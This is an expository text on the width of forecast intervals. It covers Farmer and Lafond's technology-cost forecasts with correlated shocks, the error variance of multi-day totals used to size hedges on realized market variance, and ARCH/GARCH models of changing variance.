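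The selection of technologies somewhat favours the forecasts. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's full record to judge whether its improvement was significant, but a forecaster at an earlier date would not have had that record. The 13 technologies they dropped include crude oil, maize and nuclear electricity, whose costs did not clearly fall. The results therefore apply to technologies already known to have improved.

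For each technology, they fitted the model to six yearly prices (five yearly changes) ending in a past year, then forecast every later year on record up to 20 years ahead. They moved forward one year at a time and repeated this, which gave 6,391 forecasts with known outcomes. Such a short window leaves far more outcomes to test against, though it is not the best choice for real forecasting.

### The formula with uncorrelated shocks

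The model is a random walk with a trend, usually called a drift. If y is the logarithm of the cost, then

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + εₜ

where μ is the average yearly change and εₜ is the shock. In logarithms, a constant percentage fall each year is a straight line. Earlier studies usually fitted such a line directly and treated each year's distance from it as a separate shock that disappears the next year. Farmer and Lafond found the random walk more accurate on average, especially a few years ahead.

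The forecaster doesn't know μ and estimates it by the average of the last m changes. The changes add up to the difference between the last and first prices, so the estimate is (yₜ − yₜ₋ₘ)/m. The forecast h years ahead extends this trend from the latest price, and its error has two parts:

eₜ(h) = (εₜ₊₁ + … + εₜ₊ₕ) + h(μ − estimated μ)

The first part is the accumulated shocks. If they are uncorrelated with variance σ², their sum has variance hσ², the standard result for a random walk. The second part is the error in the estimated trend. The estimate is off by the average of m past shocks, which has variance σ²/m, and the forecast repeats this error in each of the h years. Multiplying an error by h multiplies its variance by h², so the total is

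Var[eₜ(h)] = σ²(h + h²/m)

Farmer and Lafond credit the second term to a 1991 paper by Sampson, who showed that a squared term also appears when the forecaster fits a straight line and when the shocks are of more general kinds. The standard formula leaves out the second term. With a window of five changes, the two terms are equal at five years. At twenty years, the trend error makes up 80% of the variance with a window of five changes and 38% with a window of 33.

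The forecaster must also estimate σ² from the same few changes. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by replacing the normal distribution with Student's t, which has a larger multiplier when data are scarce. With five changes, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78 instead of 1.96. The expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated variance, also rises by a factor of (m−1)/(m−3), where m is the number of changes, so it doubles when m = 5.

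### Adding correlation between neighbouring years

To allow for correlation, Farmer and Lafond let part of each year's shock carry over into the next:

εₜ = vₜ + θvₜ₋₁

The components vₜ are uncorrelated with each other, and θ is the fraction of each that carries over into the next year's shock. Shocks in neighbouring years have a correlation of θ/(1 + θ²). Shocks two or more years apart are uncorrelated, unlike in the AR(1) example, where the correlation faded gradually.

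The forecaster still extends the average past change and ignores θ. Each component v enters the forecast error with a weight that depends on its date:

| Component | How many | Weight in the forecast error |
|---|---|---|
| Final forecast year | 1 | 1 |
| Earlier forecast years | h − 1 | 1 + θ |
| Latest observed year | 1 | θ − h/m |
| Other years in the window | m − 1 | −(1 + θ)h/m |
| Year just before the window | 1 | −θh/m |

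Most future components count 1 + θ times, because each affects two yearly changes before the forecast date arrives. The final one has time to affect only one. Since the components are uncorrelated, the variance of the error is the variance of v times the sum of the squared weights. Farmer and Lafond call this sum A*, and it simplifies to

A* = −2θ + (1 + 2(m−1)θ/m + θ²)(h + h²/m)

With θ = 0, this is h + h²/m again. If the window is very long, the trend error disappears and only the accumulated shocks remain. The variance ratio is then

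(1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²) − 2θ/[(1 + θ²)h]

For θ = 0.63, the value that best matched the observed errors, this is 1.90 − 0.90/h. The table assumes normal shocks with a variance of 1.

| Horizon (years) | Variance, uncorrelated | Variance, θ = 0.63 | Variance ratio | Actual coverage of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 95.0% |
| 2 | 2 | 2.90 | 1.45 | 89.6% |
| 5 | 5 | 8.61 | 1.72 | 86.5% |
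| 10 | 10 | 18.12 | 1.81 | 85.5% |
| 20 | 20 | 37.14 | 1.86 | 85.0% |

The ratio grows and then levels off because only neighbouring shocks are correlated. Their correlation is 0.45, so each neighbouring pair adds 0.90 times the variance of one shock. A forecast contains one fewer pair than shocks, so the number of pairs per shock rises from zero at one year ahead to 0.5 at two years and 0.95 at twenty. The ratio therefore levels off near 1.9, although the missing variance keeps growing by the same amount each year.

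With a window of five changes, the ratio is 0.97 at one year, 1.63 at five and 1.71 at twenty. It starts slightly below 1 because the latest observed component moves next year's price and the estimated trend in the same direction, so the two effects partly cancel in the forecast error.

When shocks are positively correlated, short windows also make the estimated variance too low, because neighbouring changes resemble each other and so vary less around their own average than changes over a long record do. For θ = 0.63 and five changes, the estimate is on average 18% too low. Dividing the ratio of 1.71 by 0.82 gives 2.1, so at long horizons the squared errors should be roughly twice as large as a forecaster who assumes uncorrelated shocks would expect.

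### Results of the 6,391 forecasts

The observed errors were about that large. With θ = 0, the predicted squared errors were about half the observed ones. If the errors still have the shape of a Student's t distribution but their squares are twice as large as predicted, a nominal 95% interval contains about 88% of outcomes.

Because the forecasts overlap, Farmer and Lafond could not treat the 6,391 errors as independent. Instead, they simulated thousands of datasets for a given θ, each with 53 series of the same lengths, trends and volatilities as the real ones, and repeated all the forecasts on each dataset. The spread of the results gave the range of error that chance could produce under that θ. The observed errors were well outside the range for θ = 0. For θ = 0.25, they were slightly above the range at one to six years and just within it at longer horizons.

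With θ = 0.63, the predicted errors matched the observed ones well from three to twenty years ahead. At one and two years the observed errors were still higher than predicted, though within the simulated range. Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to give the best average match over the twenty horizons, so part of the agreement follows from that choice. But one value had to fit all twenty horizons, and the shape of the error distribution provided a further check. They measured its distance from Student's t in three ways. Depending on the measure, 16% to 21% of datasets simulated with θ = 0.63 were at least as far from Student's t as the real data, compared with about 1% or less for θ = 0.25.

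At the longer horizons, costs also tended to fall slightly more slowly than predicted. Up to eleven years ahead the difference could be chance, but beyond that there was some evidence of a real bias. A symmetric interval does not account for this bias, so more outcomes fall above the interval than below it.

### Whether the shocks are really that correlated

Errors twice as large as predicted do not prove that neighbouring shocks have a correlation of 0.45. Farmer and Lafond estimated θ directly from each technology's full record and found an average of only 0.27, after excluding eight series with implausible estimates close to 1 or −1. Weighting the series by the number of forecasts each supplied gave 0.25. For a long window, θ = 0.25 implies a variance ratio of at most 1.47 and coverage of about 89%, compared with 1.90 and 84% for θ = 0.63.

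Even the lower figure may come from how the data were compiled, because many of the observations are yearly averages. Suppose prices follow a random walk within the year and a shock arrives in October. It affects only the last few months of that year's average but all of the next year's, so one shock appears as two successive changes in the same direction. Farmer and Lafond cite a 1960 paper by Working on this effect. For a random walk averaged over many dates in each year, the correlation between successive yearly changes approaches 0.25, which corresponds to θ = 0.27, the same as the average estimate. The correlation still makes the interval too narrow, but it is not necessarily evidence about how technology improves.

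The direct estimates, however, are probably too low. Estimating a correlation requires subtracting the average change first, which biases the result downwards in a short series. With 15 yearly changes, the expected estimate is about −0.07 even when the shocks are uncorrelated. Farmer and Lafond doubt that averaging over technologies is enough to overcome the poor quality of the individual estimates.

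Another of Farmer and Lafond's experiments provides stronger evidence against θ = 0.63. If θ were 0.63, a simple correction based on the latest change, like Goldberger's for AR(1) errors, should reduce the mean squared one-year error by nearly a fifth, even with a five-change window. If θ were 0.25, the reduction should be about 5%. When they added a correction of this kind, the improvement was only a few percent. The value of θ that gave the most accurate forecasts also rose with the horizon, from 0.26 at one year to 0.40 at two and 0.66 at ten. If the model were right, the same value should work best at every horizon, apart from sampling error.

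Changing trends could explain some of the remaining error. If a technology improves at 15% a year for a decade and then at 5%, successive changes will be on the same side of the long-run average, much as they would be if shocks were correlated. A forecaster with a six-year record cannot easily tell the two apart. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, found a similar discrepancy in a related model, which predicts costs from cumulative production instead of time. Direct estimates of the correlation parameter averaged 0.19, but matching the forecast errors gave about 0.4. The matching value changed with the window length and the longest horizon included, which they took as a sign that the parameters were changing or the model was wrong.

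Two of Farmer and Lafond's results limit how much the trends can have changed. First, errors grew with the horizon at about the rate the formula predicts. If trends had drifted a great deal, errors could have grown faster than the square of the horizon. Second, errors fell as the window lengthened from 4 to 16 changes, roughly as they should if the trend were constant. With a lot of drift, old data would have become misleading and longer windows would have stopped helping. Fewer than a third of the technologies had records long enough to test windows above 16, so the evidence there is weaker.

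Unusually large shocks probably explain some of the excess error at short horizons. Correlation has little effect on a one-year forecast, yet the observed one-year errors were higher than predicted even with θ = 0.63. In Farmer and Lafond's simulations, heavy-tailed shocks, which take extreme values more often than normally distributed ones, raised errors mostly at short horizons and did not explain the excess at ten or twenty years.

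The value 0.63 is therefore best treated as a correction factor. It gives intervals of about the right width for these technologies and short windows, but it probably combines real correlation, yearly averaging and changes in trend. Applying it to a single technology with a long record means also assuming that these errors affect it as much as the others.

### The solar forecast and its outcome

Farmer and Lafond applied the method to solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. From 33 yearly changes, they estimated that the logarithm of the price fell by an average of 0.10 a year, or about 10%, with a shock standard deviation of 0.15. They used θ = 0.63. The table compares their forecast with one that assumes uncorrelated shocks, both in 2013 dollars per watt.

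| Year | Median | Log standard deviation, uncorrelated | 95% interval | Log standard deviation, θ = 0.63 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.10 to 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.07 to 1.26 |
| 2025 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.08 to 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.05 to 1.23 |
| 2030 | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.03 to 0.67 | 1.03 | 0.02 to 1.13 |

The correlation does not change the median, but it greatly changes the probability of unlikely outcomes. Farmer and Lafond put the chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%. With uncorrelated shocks, it would have been 1.3%.

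The solar record shows almost no sign of correlation. Its estimated θ is 0.05, with a standard error of about 0.17 from 33 changes, so the 0.63 used for the wider interval is more than three standard errors away. The wider interval is therefore based entirely on data from other technologies. Those data are still relevant to solar if the extra error comes from changes in trend, because a trend that has held steady for 33 years can still change. If it comes only from correlation between neighbouring years, the narrower interval is better for solar.

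*Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) gives a typical module cost of $260 per kilowatt for 2023, in 2020 dollars. US prices rose by about 12% between 2013 and 2020, so this is about $0.23 per watt in 2013 dollars. That is 23% below the forecast median of $0.30 for 2023, a difference of about half a standard deviation if shocks are uncorrelated and about a third of a standard deviation if θ = 0.63.

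The point forecast did well, considering that the price fell by more than 70% in ten years. But the result provides almost no evidence about the width of the interval, because an outcome so close to the median was likely under both assumptions. Only a price below $0.10 or above $0.87 would have been outside the narrower interval.

A change in trend would also take a long time to detect with this forecast. Suppose module prices stopped falling in 2023 and stayed at $0.23. They would be slightly below the forecast median in 2025 and about 50% above it in 2030, and they would not leave even the narrower 95% interval until the 2050s. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), a report from the International Renewable Energy Agency, describes solar power costs as beginning to stabilise after more than a decade of steep declines, but those costs are for the whole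 system, of which modules are only a part.

Baumgärtner and Farmer still calculate errors the same way, and they report that renewable costs have typically fallen within the 95% intervals of forecasts made with this method. This is encouraging but doesn't establish that coverage is 95%. Solar and wind provide only two global cost histories, and successive forecasts of the same history overlap. Intervals that were far too wide would also contain nearly every outcome.

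Baumgärtner and Farmer model the difference between a country's solar installation costs, excluding modules, and the global average as an AR(1) with a coefficient of about 0.85. Shocks to this difference fade, so a country's costs tend to return towards the average over about five to seven years. The forecast error in a country's cost relative to the global average therefore levels off as the horizon lengthens, while the error in the global average continues to grow.

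### Forecasting from cumulative production

*Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) reviews a decade of this work at Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking. The work began with costs over time and has expanded to experience curves and the spread of new technologies. An experience curve, also called Wright's law, is a model in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Lafond and colleagues estimate that this percentage is 23% for solar modules.

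They model the yearly change in log cost as a coefficient times the yearly growth in log cumulative production, plus a shock. With uncorrelated shocks, the variance of the forecast error is

σ²[h + (total future growth)²/(sum of squared past growth rates)]

The first term is again the accumulated shocks. The second again comes from an estimated coefficient, but it now depends on production. If production keeps growing at the same constant rate, the second term is h²/m, as in the time-trend model. If future growth is half as fast, the term falls to a quarter of that value, because the forecaster extends the estimated relationship only half as far.

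In tests on 51 technologies, Lafond and colleagues found that experience curves were only slightly more accurate than time trends, even though the forecaster was given the true future production. Production usually grew at a fairly steady rate, and cumulative production grew even more steadily, so knowing it added little to knowing the date.

They also changed the allowance for correlation. For solar modules they used the average direct estimates, 0.19 for the experience curve and 0.23 for the time trend, instead of a value chosen to match the forecast errors. At long horizons, lowering the value from 0.63 to 0.23 reduces the variance ratio from 1.90 to 1.44 and makes the interval for the log price about 13% narrower. They did this partly for simplicity, and noted that the matching method was itself biased. The smaller values allow less for changes in trend, which the larger value may have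 accounted for.

The time trend and the experience curve will give different forecasts once deployment slows. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that, at current growth rates, solar and wind would provide all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so growth must slow before then. Their time-trend forecast for the median cost of solar electricity in 2050 is about $8 per megawatt-hour. The experience curve gives $12 to $15 under plausible deployment scenarios.

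An interval from an experience curve takes future production as given, but the forecaster must also predict production, which is highly uncertain. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, forecast deployment with S-shaped curves, in which growth is rapid at first and then slows. Their 90% interval for solar output in 2050 runs from 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year, with a median of about 85. If cumulative production varied over the same sixteenfold range and costs fell 23% with each doubling, the median module price would vary by a factor of nearly three.

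## Market variance: a formula checked against actual errors over ten days

Some decisions depend on a total over several periods rather than a single future value. A shop needs enough stock to cover all demand until the next delivery, and an investor who holds a position for ten days bears the risk of all ten. The forecast error of a total is the sum of the daily errors. Those errors are correlated, so the interval for a total needs its own formula.

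Ravagnani, Chiappari and colleagues (2026), in *Hedging market risk and uncertainty via a robust portfolio approach*, derived such a formula and checked it against directly measured errors. They forecast the variance of 13 exchange-traded funds (investment funds whose shares trade like stocks). Six hold equities, three hold bonds, and four track commodities such as oil, natural gas and gold. The data run from 2016 to 2024 and cover 2,264 trading days for most of the funds.

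### Realized variance and the hedge

A single daily return gives little information about how much the price varied that day. Realized variance estimates this variability by adding up the squared returns over short intervals within the day. Ravagnani and colleagues used five-minute returns between 10:00 and 15:30, which makes 66 intervals. If every five-minute return were either +0.1% or −0.1%, the realized variance would be 66 × 0.01 = 0.66 in squared percentage points, or a standard deviation of about 0.8%. When data were missing for some intervals, they scaled the sum up. The corporate bond fund had data for only 34 of the 66 intervals on an average day, so they nearly doubled its sum.

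The forecasts determine the size of a hedge. An investor owns one fund and sells another short, which means borrowing its shares and selling them, so that a fall in both prices brings a gain on the second to offset the loss on the first. For each unit of the first fund, the investor sells a quantity of the second called the hedge ratio. The variance of the combined position is

Var(first) + (hedge ratio)² × Var(second) − 2 × (hedge ratio) × Cov(first, second)

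This is smallest when the hedge ratio equals the covariance divided by the variance of the second fund.

The investor has only a forecast of that variance. Let V be the forecast and Θ the standard deviation of its error. Ravagnani and colleagues choose the hedge ratio that gives the lowest variance in the worst case, when the variance of the second fund can be anywhere from V − Θ to V + Θ. A higher variance always makes the hedged position riskier, so the worst case is V + Θ, and the hedge ratio becomes

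covariance / (V + Θ)

If the forecast variance is 1 and the covariance is 0.8, the hedge ratio without the allowance for uncertainty is 0.8. For totals over ten days, the median Θ was 1.3 times the fund's average variance, which would reduce the hedge ratio to 0.8/(1 + 1.3) = 0.35. If the formula understates Θ, the hedge is too large. For example, if the true Θ is 1.6, the hedge ratio should be 0.31.

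When Θ is larger than V, the range V ± Θ also describes the likely outcomes poorly, because its lower end is negative and a variance can't be negative. The hedge uses only the upper end, so this does not affect it directly.

Ravagnani and colleagues first allowed for uncertainty in the covariance too, by subtracting its forecast error from its size and setting the hedge to zero if nothing remained. With an AR(1) at ten days, the median error was 2.5 times the average covariance, and the hedge was zero on most days for nearly all pairs, so they treated the covariance forecast as exact. Their hedges then changed less from day to day than standard ones and cost less to maintain. After trading costs of 0.05% per unit traded, they gave significantly higher profits and returns relative to risk, though the improvement in extreme losses was not significant. Adding any positive number to the denominator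 makes the hedge smaller and usually steadier, so these gains do not establish that Θ is accurate.

### The error variance of a total

For the AR(1) with coefficient 0.8 and a shock variance of 1, the errors for the first two days, εₜ₊₁ and εₜ₊₂ + 0.8εₜ₊₁, add up to

εₜ₊₂ + 1.8εₜ₊₁

The sum of the two errors has variance 1 + 3.24 = 4.24. Their separate variances, 1 and 1.64, add up to 2.64. The remaining 1.6 is twice their covariance, which arises because both errors include the first shock.

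The same grouping works for any number of days. Let τ be the number of days in the total, and let Cₖ be the sum of the first k+1 shock weights, ψ₀ + ψ₁ + … + ψₖ. The first future shock affects all τ days, so it enters the error of the total with the weight C at k = τ−1. The last shock affects only the final day and has the weight C₀ = 1. If shocks are uncorrelated with constant variance, the variance of the total's error is

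σ² Σ Cₖ², summed over k = 0, 1, …, τ−1

Chudý, Karmakar and Wu (2019), in *Long-term prediction intervals of economic time series*, derive this version for the average of future values, whose variance is smaller by a factor of τ². Ravagnani and colleagues reach an equivalent result by adding the variances at each horizon and then the covariances between every pair of horizons. For horizons j and k, with j smaller than k, the covariance is

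Cov[eₜ(j), eₜ(k)] = σ²(ψ₀ψₖ₋ⱼ + ψ₁ψₖ₋ⱼ₊₁ + … + ψⱼ₋₁ψₖ₋₁)

The two errors come from forecasts made on the same day for different dates, and the longer-horizon error includes all j shocks from the shorter-horizon one.

Saoud, Kourentzes and Boylan (2021), in *Approximations for the Lead Time Variance*, examine the same problem in stock control. A common textbook method multiplies the one-step error variance by the number of periods until delivery. The result is correct if demand is independent from period to period and its mean is known, but usually too low otherwise. Another shortcut adds the variances at each horizon and ignores the covariances. The table compares both with the correct variance for the AR(1) with coefficient 0.8.

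| Days in the total | One-day variance × days | Sum of separate variances | Correct variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 9.5 | 30.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 22.9 | 115.4 |

At ten days, a nominal 95% interval based on the sum of separate variances would contain only 62% of outcomes, and one based on the first shortcut would contain only 44%. Both shortfalls can occur even when the shocks are uncorrelated and the model is correct.

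Even when demand is independent across periods, forecast errors are correlated if the forecaster has to estimate mean demand, because the same estimation error affects every future period (Prak, Teunter and Syntetos, 2016). With a mean estimated from m observations, the error in forecasting total demand over τ periods has variance σ²(τ + τ²/m). The same expression applies to a technology cost forecast with an estimated trend. Ravagnani and colleagues leave out estimation error because they assume it is small compared with other errors.

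### How the formula compared with measured errors

Ravagnani and colleagues compared the Θ given by the formula with one estimated directly from the forecasts, using an AR(1) and an AR(5) model and totals over one to ten days. The two values agreed well overall, but with the AR(1) the measured errors were larger than the formula predicted, and the gap grew with the horizon.

They suggest that the shocks may be correlated or have changing variance, contrary to the formula's assumptions. This would add terms to the covariances between forecast errors, and a total over more days contains more of these terms. They did not test this explanation.

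The comparison includes only pairs of funds for which a model fitted directly to realized variance had positive coefficients, which may have excluded funds that the model describes badly. If this rule was applied to each model separately, it was stricter for the AR(5), which has five coefficients, and the two comparisons may cover different pairs. However many pairs there are, they involve at most 13 different variance series.

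In their main analysis, Ravagnani and colleagues fitted the models to the logarithm of realized variance so that forecasts could never be negative. This makes the total a sum of exponentials rather than a weighted sum of shocks, so the formula does not apply exactly. Good agreement for the untransformed series is therefore only indirect evidence about the hedges they tested.

### What a missing lag does to a total

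An autoregression with correlated shocks is equivalent to one with more lags, so we can calculate the effect of fitting an AR(1) to a series that needs a second lag. As before, γ₀ is the variance of the series and ρₗ is its autocorrelation at lag l. ρ₁ is also the AR(1) coefficient estimated by least squares from a long record.

The forecast for day j is ρ₁ʲyₜ. The forecast of the total is therefore Ayₜ, where A = ρ₁ + ρ₁² + … + ρ₁^τ. The variance of its error is

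Var(total) + A²γ₀ − 2A Cov(total, yₜ)

A total of τ days contains τ−l pairs of days that are l days apart, so

Var(total) = γ₀[τ + 2Σ(τ−l)ρₗ], summed over l = 1, …, τ−1

The covariance with the latest value is γ₀(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_τ). The AR(1) formula gives the same expressions with ρ₁ˡ in place of every ρₗ. Let dₗ = ρₗ − ρ₁ˡ, the amount by which the actual autocorrelation exceeds the one the fitted model implies. Subtracting leaves

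true variance − formula variance = 2γ₀[Σ(τ−l)dₗ − A Σdⱼ]

where l runs from 1 to τ−1 and j from 1 to τ.

If the actual autocorrelations are higher than the model implies, the first part raises the true variance, because the future days resemble each other more and their deviations add up. The second part, the only one in a single-day forecast, lowers it, because the latest observation is also more closely related to those days.

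When a series follows an AR(2) with coefficients 0.5 and 0.3, fitting an AR(1) makes the intervals for single values too wide. The table gives the results for totals, assuming normal shocks and a series variance of 1.

| Days in the total | Formula variance | True variance | Variance ratio | Actual coverage of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 95.0% |
| 2 | 1.93 | 1.57 | 0.81 | 97.0% |
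| 5 | 11.6 | 10.6 | 0.91 | 96.0% |
| 10 | 37.3 | 42.7 | 1.15 | 93.3% |
| 20 | 96.3 | 138.7 | 1.44 | 89.8% |
| Limit | – | – | 1.86 | 85.0% |

The interval is too wide for totals of up to six days and too narrow from seven days onwards. At ten days, the formula still overstates the sum of the separate variances (9.0, against an actual 8.4), but it understates the contribution of the covariances (28.3, against an actual 34.4). The covariances matter more in longer totals because each extra day adds new pairs of days with correlated errors. The benefit from the latest observation is limited because it hardly helps to predict days far ahead.

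### Whether market variance has this pattern

The autocorrelations of market variance fade slowly, so a turbulent day raises expected variance for weeks, although much of the day-to-day change disappears immediately. In *A Simple Approximate Long-Memory Model of Realized Volatility*, Corsi (2009) proposed a model, usually called HAR, that captures this slow fading by predicting the next day's variance from averages over the past day, week and month. According to *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), HAR has become the standard benchmark.

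Ravagnani and colleagues' own forecasts also suggest that the AR(1) lacks important lags. Outside the estimation period, its errors were larger than those of the AR(5) and of a simplified HAR model based on the last five days. The HAR model's errors were slightly smaller than the AR(5)'s.

Measurement error can produce the same pattern. *Forecasting realized covariances using HAR-type models* (2024) describes realized variance as a noisy measurement of the true variance. Noise that lasts one day lowers the autocorrelation at every lag by the same proportion. The analyst's AR(1) matches the lowered one-day autocorrelation and raises it to the power of the number of days to get the longer lags, so its autocorrelations fade much too fast.

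Suppose half the variance of the measured series comes from one-day noise and the other half from an AR(1) with coefficient 0.95. The fitted coefficient is then 0.475. For a total, the ratio of the true variance to the formula's is 0.87 at two days, almost exactly 1 at four and 1.74 at ten, so the true standard deviation at ten days is 32% above the formula's. In the hedging example, Θ would rise from 1.3 to 1.7 and the hedge ratio would fall from 0.35 to 0.29. With the AR(2) above, the standard deviation differs by only 7%, and the hedge ratio would fall to 0.33. The hedge is therefore less sensitive than the interval to an error in the formula.

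More than one kind of missing lag can make the formula understate the error at ten days. In the AR(1) with coefficient 0.8 and a shock correlation of 0.3, autocorrelations fade faster than the fitted model implies. Its variance ratio for a total peaks at about 1.27 around four and five days, falls to 1.14 at ten and eventually reaches 0.61. The gap in the measured errors keeps growing up to ten days, which fits the slowly fading case better.

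### Changing variance as an explanation

Changing variance is a less likely cause of the gap. If shocks are uncorrelated but vary in size, their variances average out to σ² over many forecasts, so with the right coefficients the average squared error matches the formula. A gap could still appear if shocks were larger in the forecast period than in the estimation period, but then the AR(5) forecasts should have a gap too.

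But shocks to market variance do change in size. In *The Volatility of Realized Volatility*, Corsi, Kretschmer and colleagues (2005) studied 5,040 trading days of futures on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, from 1985 to 2004. They modelled the square root of realized variance with HAR and with another model designed for slowly fading autocorrelations. Large residuals tended to follow large residuals in both models, even when they used logarithms. The published version, by Corsi, Mittnik and colleagues (2008), reports the same for logarithmic realized variance.

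Part of the reason is that measurement error grows with the variance being measured. If volatility is constant within the day and there are M intervals, the standard deviation of the error is about √(2/M) times the true variance. This is 17% for 66 intervals and 24% for the 34 available on an average day for the corporate bond fund. A later version of HAR, called HARQ, therefore varies the weight on the latest day according to an estimate of how precisely that day's variance was measured.

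Corsi and colleagues added a GARCH equation, which lets the variance of the shocks depend on recent squared shocks. The estimated weight on the previous day's volatility then fell from 0.50 to 0.23, and the weight on the past week rose from 0.21 to 0.45. Changing variance can affect the formula indirectly, because ordinary estimates give turbulent days too much influence and the shock weights depend on those estimates. *HARNet* (2022) describes changing variance in these series as well known, and gives less weight in estimation to days with high predicted variance.

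The addition also made point forecasts more accurate from one day to 22 days ahead, with larger gains at longer horizons, but a normal distribution was still inadequate. The residuals of the original HAR model had a kurtosis of 609, compared with 3 for a normal distribution, probably because of a few extreme days in a period that includes the crash of October 1987. Only models with a skewed, heavy-tailed distribution gave accurate probabilities for the range of outcomes. Catania and Proietti (2020) report in *Forecasting volatility with time-varying leverage and volatility of volatility effects* that a more flexible model of the changing variance can improve on both the point and probability forecasts of HAR with GARCH.

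The main problem for the hedge is that the formula gives the same Θ for a given horizon in calm and turbulent markets. Suppose Θ is 1.3 times the average variance and the covariance is always 0.8 times the current variance. In a calm period with a quarter of the average variance, the hedge ratio is 0.2/1.55 = 0.13. In a turbulent period with four times the average variance, it is 3.2/5.3 = 0.60. If the forecast error grew in proportion to the variance, the hedge ratio would be 0.35 in both periods. So even if Θ is accurate on average, it can lead to hedges that are too small in calm markets and too large in turbulent ones.

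### Averages over 20 to 130 days

Chudý and colleagues tested forecast intervals for longer periods on squared daily S&P 500 returns from 1926 to 2014. A squared daily return is a much noisier measure of variance than a sum of squared five-minute returns. They fitted models to 260 days at a time and forecast the average over the next 20 to 130 days. The models could include up to four lags, slowly fading autocorrelations and a GARCH equation, which allowed for both causes that Ravagnani and colleagues suggest.

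The intervals from the formula were still much too narrow. Nominal 90% intervals contained 73% of outcomes at 20 days, 60% at 60 days and 44% at 130 days. For returns, which are much less persistent than their squares, coverage fell from 83% at 20 days to 69% at 130 days.

Short estimation periods explain part of the shortfall. Even when correlation is short-lived, a mean estimated from 260 days has half the error variance of an average over the next 130. The total error variance is then 1.5 times what a formula that ignores estimation error gives, and coverage falls from 90% to about 82%. In a simulation of such a series, Chudý and colleagues found 76% coverage for an interval whose long-run variance was also estimated from the same 260 days. For a persistent series like squared returns, a year of data may come entirely from a calm or a turbulent period, which makes the estimated mean much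 less reliable.

An interval based on averages of resampled blocks of past data did better on squared returns, after a transformation that reduced the persistence of the series. It contained 93% of outcomes at 20 days and 87% at 130. The typical interval was about twice as wide as the formula's at 20 days and more than three times as wide at 130.

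## Exchange rates: when calm and turbulent periods alternate

The size of today's change in an exchange rate helps predict the size of tomorrow's, but its direction is almost no help in predicting tomorrow's direction. In *A Conditionally Heteroskedastic Time Series Model for Speculative Prices*, Bollerslev (1987) describes changes in speculative prices as mostly uncorrelated over time but alternating between volatile and tranquil periods. Such shocks satisfy the standard formula's assumption that shocks are uncorrelated but violate its other main assumption, that their variance is constant.

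### Uncorrelated shocks with correlated sizes

Suppose a coin toss decides whether each shock is up or down. Shocks have a size of 1 in calm periods and 3 in turbulent ones, and both kinds of period last for months. The product of two neighbouring shocks is +9 as often as −9 within a turbulent period, and +1 as often as −1 within a calm one, so it averages zero and the shocks are uncorrelated. Their squares are strongly correlated, because a 9 usually follows a 9 and a 1 usually follows a 1.

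The cross terms in the variance of the forecast error are therefore still zero, but the forecaster can no longer use the same variance for every future shock. These variances depend on how turbulent the series is when the forecast is made.

Engle (1982), in *Autoregressive Conditional Heteroscedasticity with Estimates of the Variance of United Kingdom Inflation*, proposed a model for this dependence, known by its initials as ARCH. In the simplest version,

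εₜ = σₜzₜ, with σₜ² = α₀ + α₁εₜ₋₁²

where the zₜ are independent with mean zero and variance 1. A large shock in either direction raises the variance of the next one. Since the sign of zₜ is unpredictable, the shocks themselves remain uncorrelated.

Engle applied the model to quarterly British inflation from 1958 to 1977, which he predicted from its own past values and from wages. The usual tests of the residuals showed no problem. A test for serial correlation up to six lags gave a statistic of 4.53, far below the 5% threshold of 12.6. Engle then regressed each squared residual on the previous four and multiplied the R² by the number of observations, which gave 15.2, well above the threshold of 9.5. With only one lag, the same test was not significant.

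The ARCH model's one-step standard deviation ranged from 0.5% to 2.2%. It averaged about 0.6% in the last four years of the 1960s and 1.5% from 1974. The constant-variance model used 0.94% throughout. If the ARCH estimates are right, a 95% interval based on 0.94% would have contained over 99% of outcomes in the late 1960s but only about 78% from 1974.

Engle also counted the misses, meaning residuals more than two standard deviations from zero. Normally distributed shocks would produce 3.5 on average in 77 quarters. The constant-variance model had five and the ARCH model three, so neither total is surprising. But the constant-variance model's five misses all fell between the first quarter of 1974 and the second quarter of 1976. If five misses fell at random among 77 quarters, the chance that they would all fall within some ten-quarter span is about 1 in 2,300. Engle counted the misses in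 the same quarters he used to fit the models, not in new data.

### The expected variance several steps ahead

In Engle's inflation model, the variance depends on the last four shocks and on nothing earlier. Bollerslev (1986), in *Generalized autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity*, added the previous variance to the equation, which gives the model a longer memory with few coefficients. The most common version, GARCH(1,1), is

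σₜ₊₁² = ω + αεₜ² + βσₜ²

The coefficient α determines how strongly the latest squared shock affects the variance, and β how much of the previous variance carries over. If α + β is below 1, the variance has a long-run level

σ² = ω/(1 − α − β)

Subtracting this level from both sides of the GARCH equation gives

σₜ₊₁² − σ² = α(εₜ² − σ²) + β(σₜ² − σ²)

At time t the forecaster knows the latest shock, and therefore knows σₜ₊₁² exactly. One step further ahead, the squared shock is still unknown, but its expected value is the variance σₜ₊₁². The expected gap at that step is therefore α + β times the gap at the step before. Repeating the argument gives

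expected σₜ₊ₕ² = σ² + (α + β)ʰ⁻¹(σₜ₊₁² − σ²)

The expected variance starts at its current value and moves toward its long-run level, with the gap shrinking by a constant percentage each step. With α = 0.10 and β = 0.85, the gap shrinks by 5% per step and halves in about 14 steps.

Putting these expected variances into the sum of squared shock weights gives the variance of the h-step forecast error:

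Var[eₜ(h)] = σ²Σψᵢ² + (σₜ₊₁² − σ²) Σψᵢ²(α + β)ʰ⁻¹⁻ⁱ

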